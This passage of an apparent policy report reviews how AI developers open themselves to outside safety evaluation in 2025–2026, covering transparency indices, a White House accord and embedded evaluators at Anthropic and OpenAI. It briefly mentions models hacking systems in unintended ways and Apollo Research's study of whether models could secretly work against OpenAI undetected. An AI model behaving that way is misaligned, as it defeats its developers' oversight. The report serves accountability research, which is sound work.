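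Developers differ greatly in how often they invite this kind of scrutiny. METR's *Featured Research* lists six partnerships between October 2025 and August 2026. Four concern Anthropic alone, one is the Hugging Face inquiry at OpenAI, and the sixth is the joint report. Some of the criticism of Anthropic therefore results from its openness.

#### Mistral and the Chinese developers

Mistral and Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, promised in Seoul in 2024 to publish safety frameworks. In December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with a published policy, and neither was among them. Mistral has since come last in the Future of Life Institute's index. Mistral has signed the EU code, so the AI Office should receive reports from it that the public does not see.

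In December 2024, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu and other Chinese companies signed safety commitments organised by a Chinese industry association, including testing their models for risks and being more open about them. DeepSeek partly met these commitments in September 2025, when it published safety tests of its R1 model with a peer-reviewed paper in *Nature*. The paper's referees were independent, but they reviewed a scientific article rather than auditing the company, and the model had been public since January.

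Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the weights of many of their models. Outsiders can therefore test these models without asking permission, which they can't do with most of Anthropic's or OpenAI's. They still can't see incidents, unreleased models or how the companies decide on releases.

### A shared questionnaire and a transparency score

One common reporting format already has the backing of the G7 governments. They agreed a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in 2023, under the name Hiroshima AI Process. In February 2025, the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation for economic policy, launched a questionnaire through which organisations report how they apply the code. It has seven sections:

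- identifying and evaluating risks
- managing risks and protecting information
- reporting openly on models
- governance and the handling of incidents
- marking AI-generated content
- research on safety
- wider human and global interests

Twenty organisations filed answers in the first round that spring, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta, xAI, Mistral and the leading Chinese developers did not. The OECD publishes the answers on its website but doesn't audit them.

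Because every organisation gets the same questions in the same order, a skipped subject is easy to spot. The answers are much harder to compare, since most questions call for a description rather than a figure. Larkfield could truthfully answer that it monitors its agents automatically and is extending the system to new tools, without mentioning that the monitor covered 71% of sessions instead of the promised 95%. The OECD could fix much of this by adding a few numerical questions with rules for how to count. It already has the website and the participation of governments and some of the largest developers.

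Researchers at Stanford and other universities publish the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose about how they build a model, what it can do and how people use it. In the December 2025 edition, the average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored highest, with 95, and xAI and the image company Midjourney scored lowest, with 14 each. The companies disclosed least about training data, computing power and the effects of their models after release.

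The researchers changed the indicators and added developers that had not been in the index before, including xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba, so the fall from 58 to 40 does not mean that companies published a third less. The ranking also depends heavily on the questions. The members of the Frontier Model Forum came in the middle of this index, but they took the top six places, ahead of IBM, when Wang and colleagues scored companies on their White House commitments. A company can score well on this index by documenting its training data thoroughly, even if it never tests whether its model could help someone build a weapon.

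### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed a one-page agreement with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, and with Greg Brockman, who signed for OpenAI. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* explains that Trump posted it as the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", but the document's title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

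Each company agreed to four layers of control. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) includes most of their wording. First, the company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical threats. Models must also not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Second, an internal team checks that this monitoring works. Third, an "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses the same thing. Fourth, an independent committee of the board receives all the findings and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

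This chain of responsibility is sensible and similar to how large companies already manage financial risks. The Future of Life Institute had criticised some frameworks for not making clear who can stop a release, and the board committee could help with that. But none of the four layers includes a deadline or a duty to publish, so a company could send an auditor's damning report to its board committee and tell the public nothing without breaking its commitments.

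The accord does not create a common auditor or a single way of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Those meetings could produce standard measures, but the companies would be choosing the measures themselves. The accord also doesn't define what it means for a safeguard to operate "as intended", so a company that set modest aims for its safeguards could pass easily, as it could under the Illinois law.

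Trump called the accord "morally binding". It has no enforcement mechanism, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, although the accord's text says it may one day make sense to turn the steps into law. A federal task force that Trump announced on 4 October has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The report is therefore due around the start of February 2027.

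### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The accord came 17 days after a more specific pledge. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to place independent evaluators inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day.

The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was Accenture, a consulting firm, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly and that the two have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. Accenture might not qualify to review a Risk Report, because Anthropic bars reviewers who have a financial interest in Anthropic.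 Anthropic acknowledges that the rules for funding, access and reporting are not yet settled.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR is much stronger. Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. METR can publish assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic can't block them. Anthropic can ask METR to remove only a few kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of a model's architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

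METR is the only evaluator in the top tier of a three-tier system. Evaluators in the middle tier have less access but can publish without approval. In the lowest tier, groups such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Although Accenture came first, it must therefore either have less access than METR or not have started yet.

In January, Brundage and colleagues said current practice reached, at best, the lowest of their four assurance levels. METR should be able to reach the second level at Anthropic because it can interview staff, see internal records and compare several models. It would then be the first outsider able to check a claim about the whole company, such as that every model was tested before staff used it. But Anthropic granted this access voluntarily and could presumably end it.

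#### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms at length.

| Assessor | Task | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed; a second study depends on agreeing its scope |
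| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI chose credible assessors and asked them good questions, but he does not accept that it has kept Altman's promise. The projects are short, the assessors can't read OpenAI's internal Slack, and OpenAI limits which staff they can speak to. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. OpenAI did not mention Altman's promise when it presented the agreements as its way of meeting the White House accord. The agreements do satisfy the accord, which is worded more loosely than the promise.

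The publication rules are partly reassuring. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how a removal affects its conclusions. However, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes the fact in another way. In the Larkfield audit, a tester said in an interview that her team had copied old biology scores. Under Apollo's terms, an auditor would have had to find the matching records or ask the company to confirm her statement before publishing this. Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something, so readers would at least know that something was missing.

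The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed also see the agreements as a retreat. Mikita Balesni recalled that during his last week there, he saw outside assessors bargain with OpenAI over small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why the assessors had to bargain, given Altman's promise. The three are in dispute with the company, but the published terms support them on this point.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has solved the problem of how to fund outside evaluators. In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, says evaluators need a viable business model. METR already has six researchers at Anthropic and a separate project at OpenAI, which is a lot for such a small organisation.

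Even with better access, testing has scientific limits. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to know whether a test result holds outside the test setting. Embedded evaluators can partly overcome this problem by reading records of models' real work, which outside testers rarely see.

### Promises and practice by December 2026

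By December, METR was working inside Anthropic, and OpenAI had signed contracts whose main results will probably not appear before 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI are the only signatories of the White House accord known to have named outside evaluators since signing it. The table leaves out legal duties.

| Company | Promised | Done | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Risk Reports every 3–6 months and public goals (February 2026); embedded evaluators (12 September); accord (29 September) | Reports in February, April and August 2026; METR review (May); METR staff embedded (autumn) | Own measures and ratings; no compulsory review yet |
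| OpenAI | Embedded evaluators with employee-level access (12 September 2026); accord (29 September) | System cards with releases; Hugging Face inquiry (August); four limited agreements (16 November) | No regular company-wide report; nobody checks compliance with its own rules |
| Google DeepMind | Accord (29 September 2026) | Model cards with releases; took part in METR's joint report (May) | No regular company-wide report; no auditor known |
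| Meta | Accord (29 September 2026) | Took part in METR's joint report (May 2026) | No regular company-wide report; no auditor known |
| xAI | Accord (29 September 2026) | Model cards (July and August 2026) | Dropped its numerical limit on lying (June); no auditor known |
| Nvidia | Accord (29 September 2026) | Published safety framework (by December 2025) | No auditor known |
| Microsoft | Public reporting under the White House commitments (July 2023) | Yearly responsible-AI report since May 2024; Hiroshima questionnaire (2025) | No fixed set of measures; not a party to the accord |
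| Mistral | Safety framework (May 2024) | Open weights that outsiders can test | No framework in METR's December 2025 count |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai | Chinese industry commitments (December 2024); Z.ai also promised a framework (May 2024) | DeepSeek's safety tests in *Nature* (September 2025) | No framework in METR's December 2025 count; no company-wide audit known |
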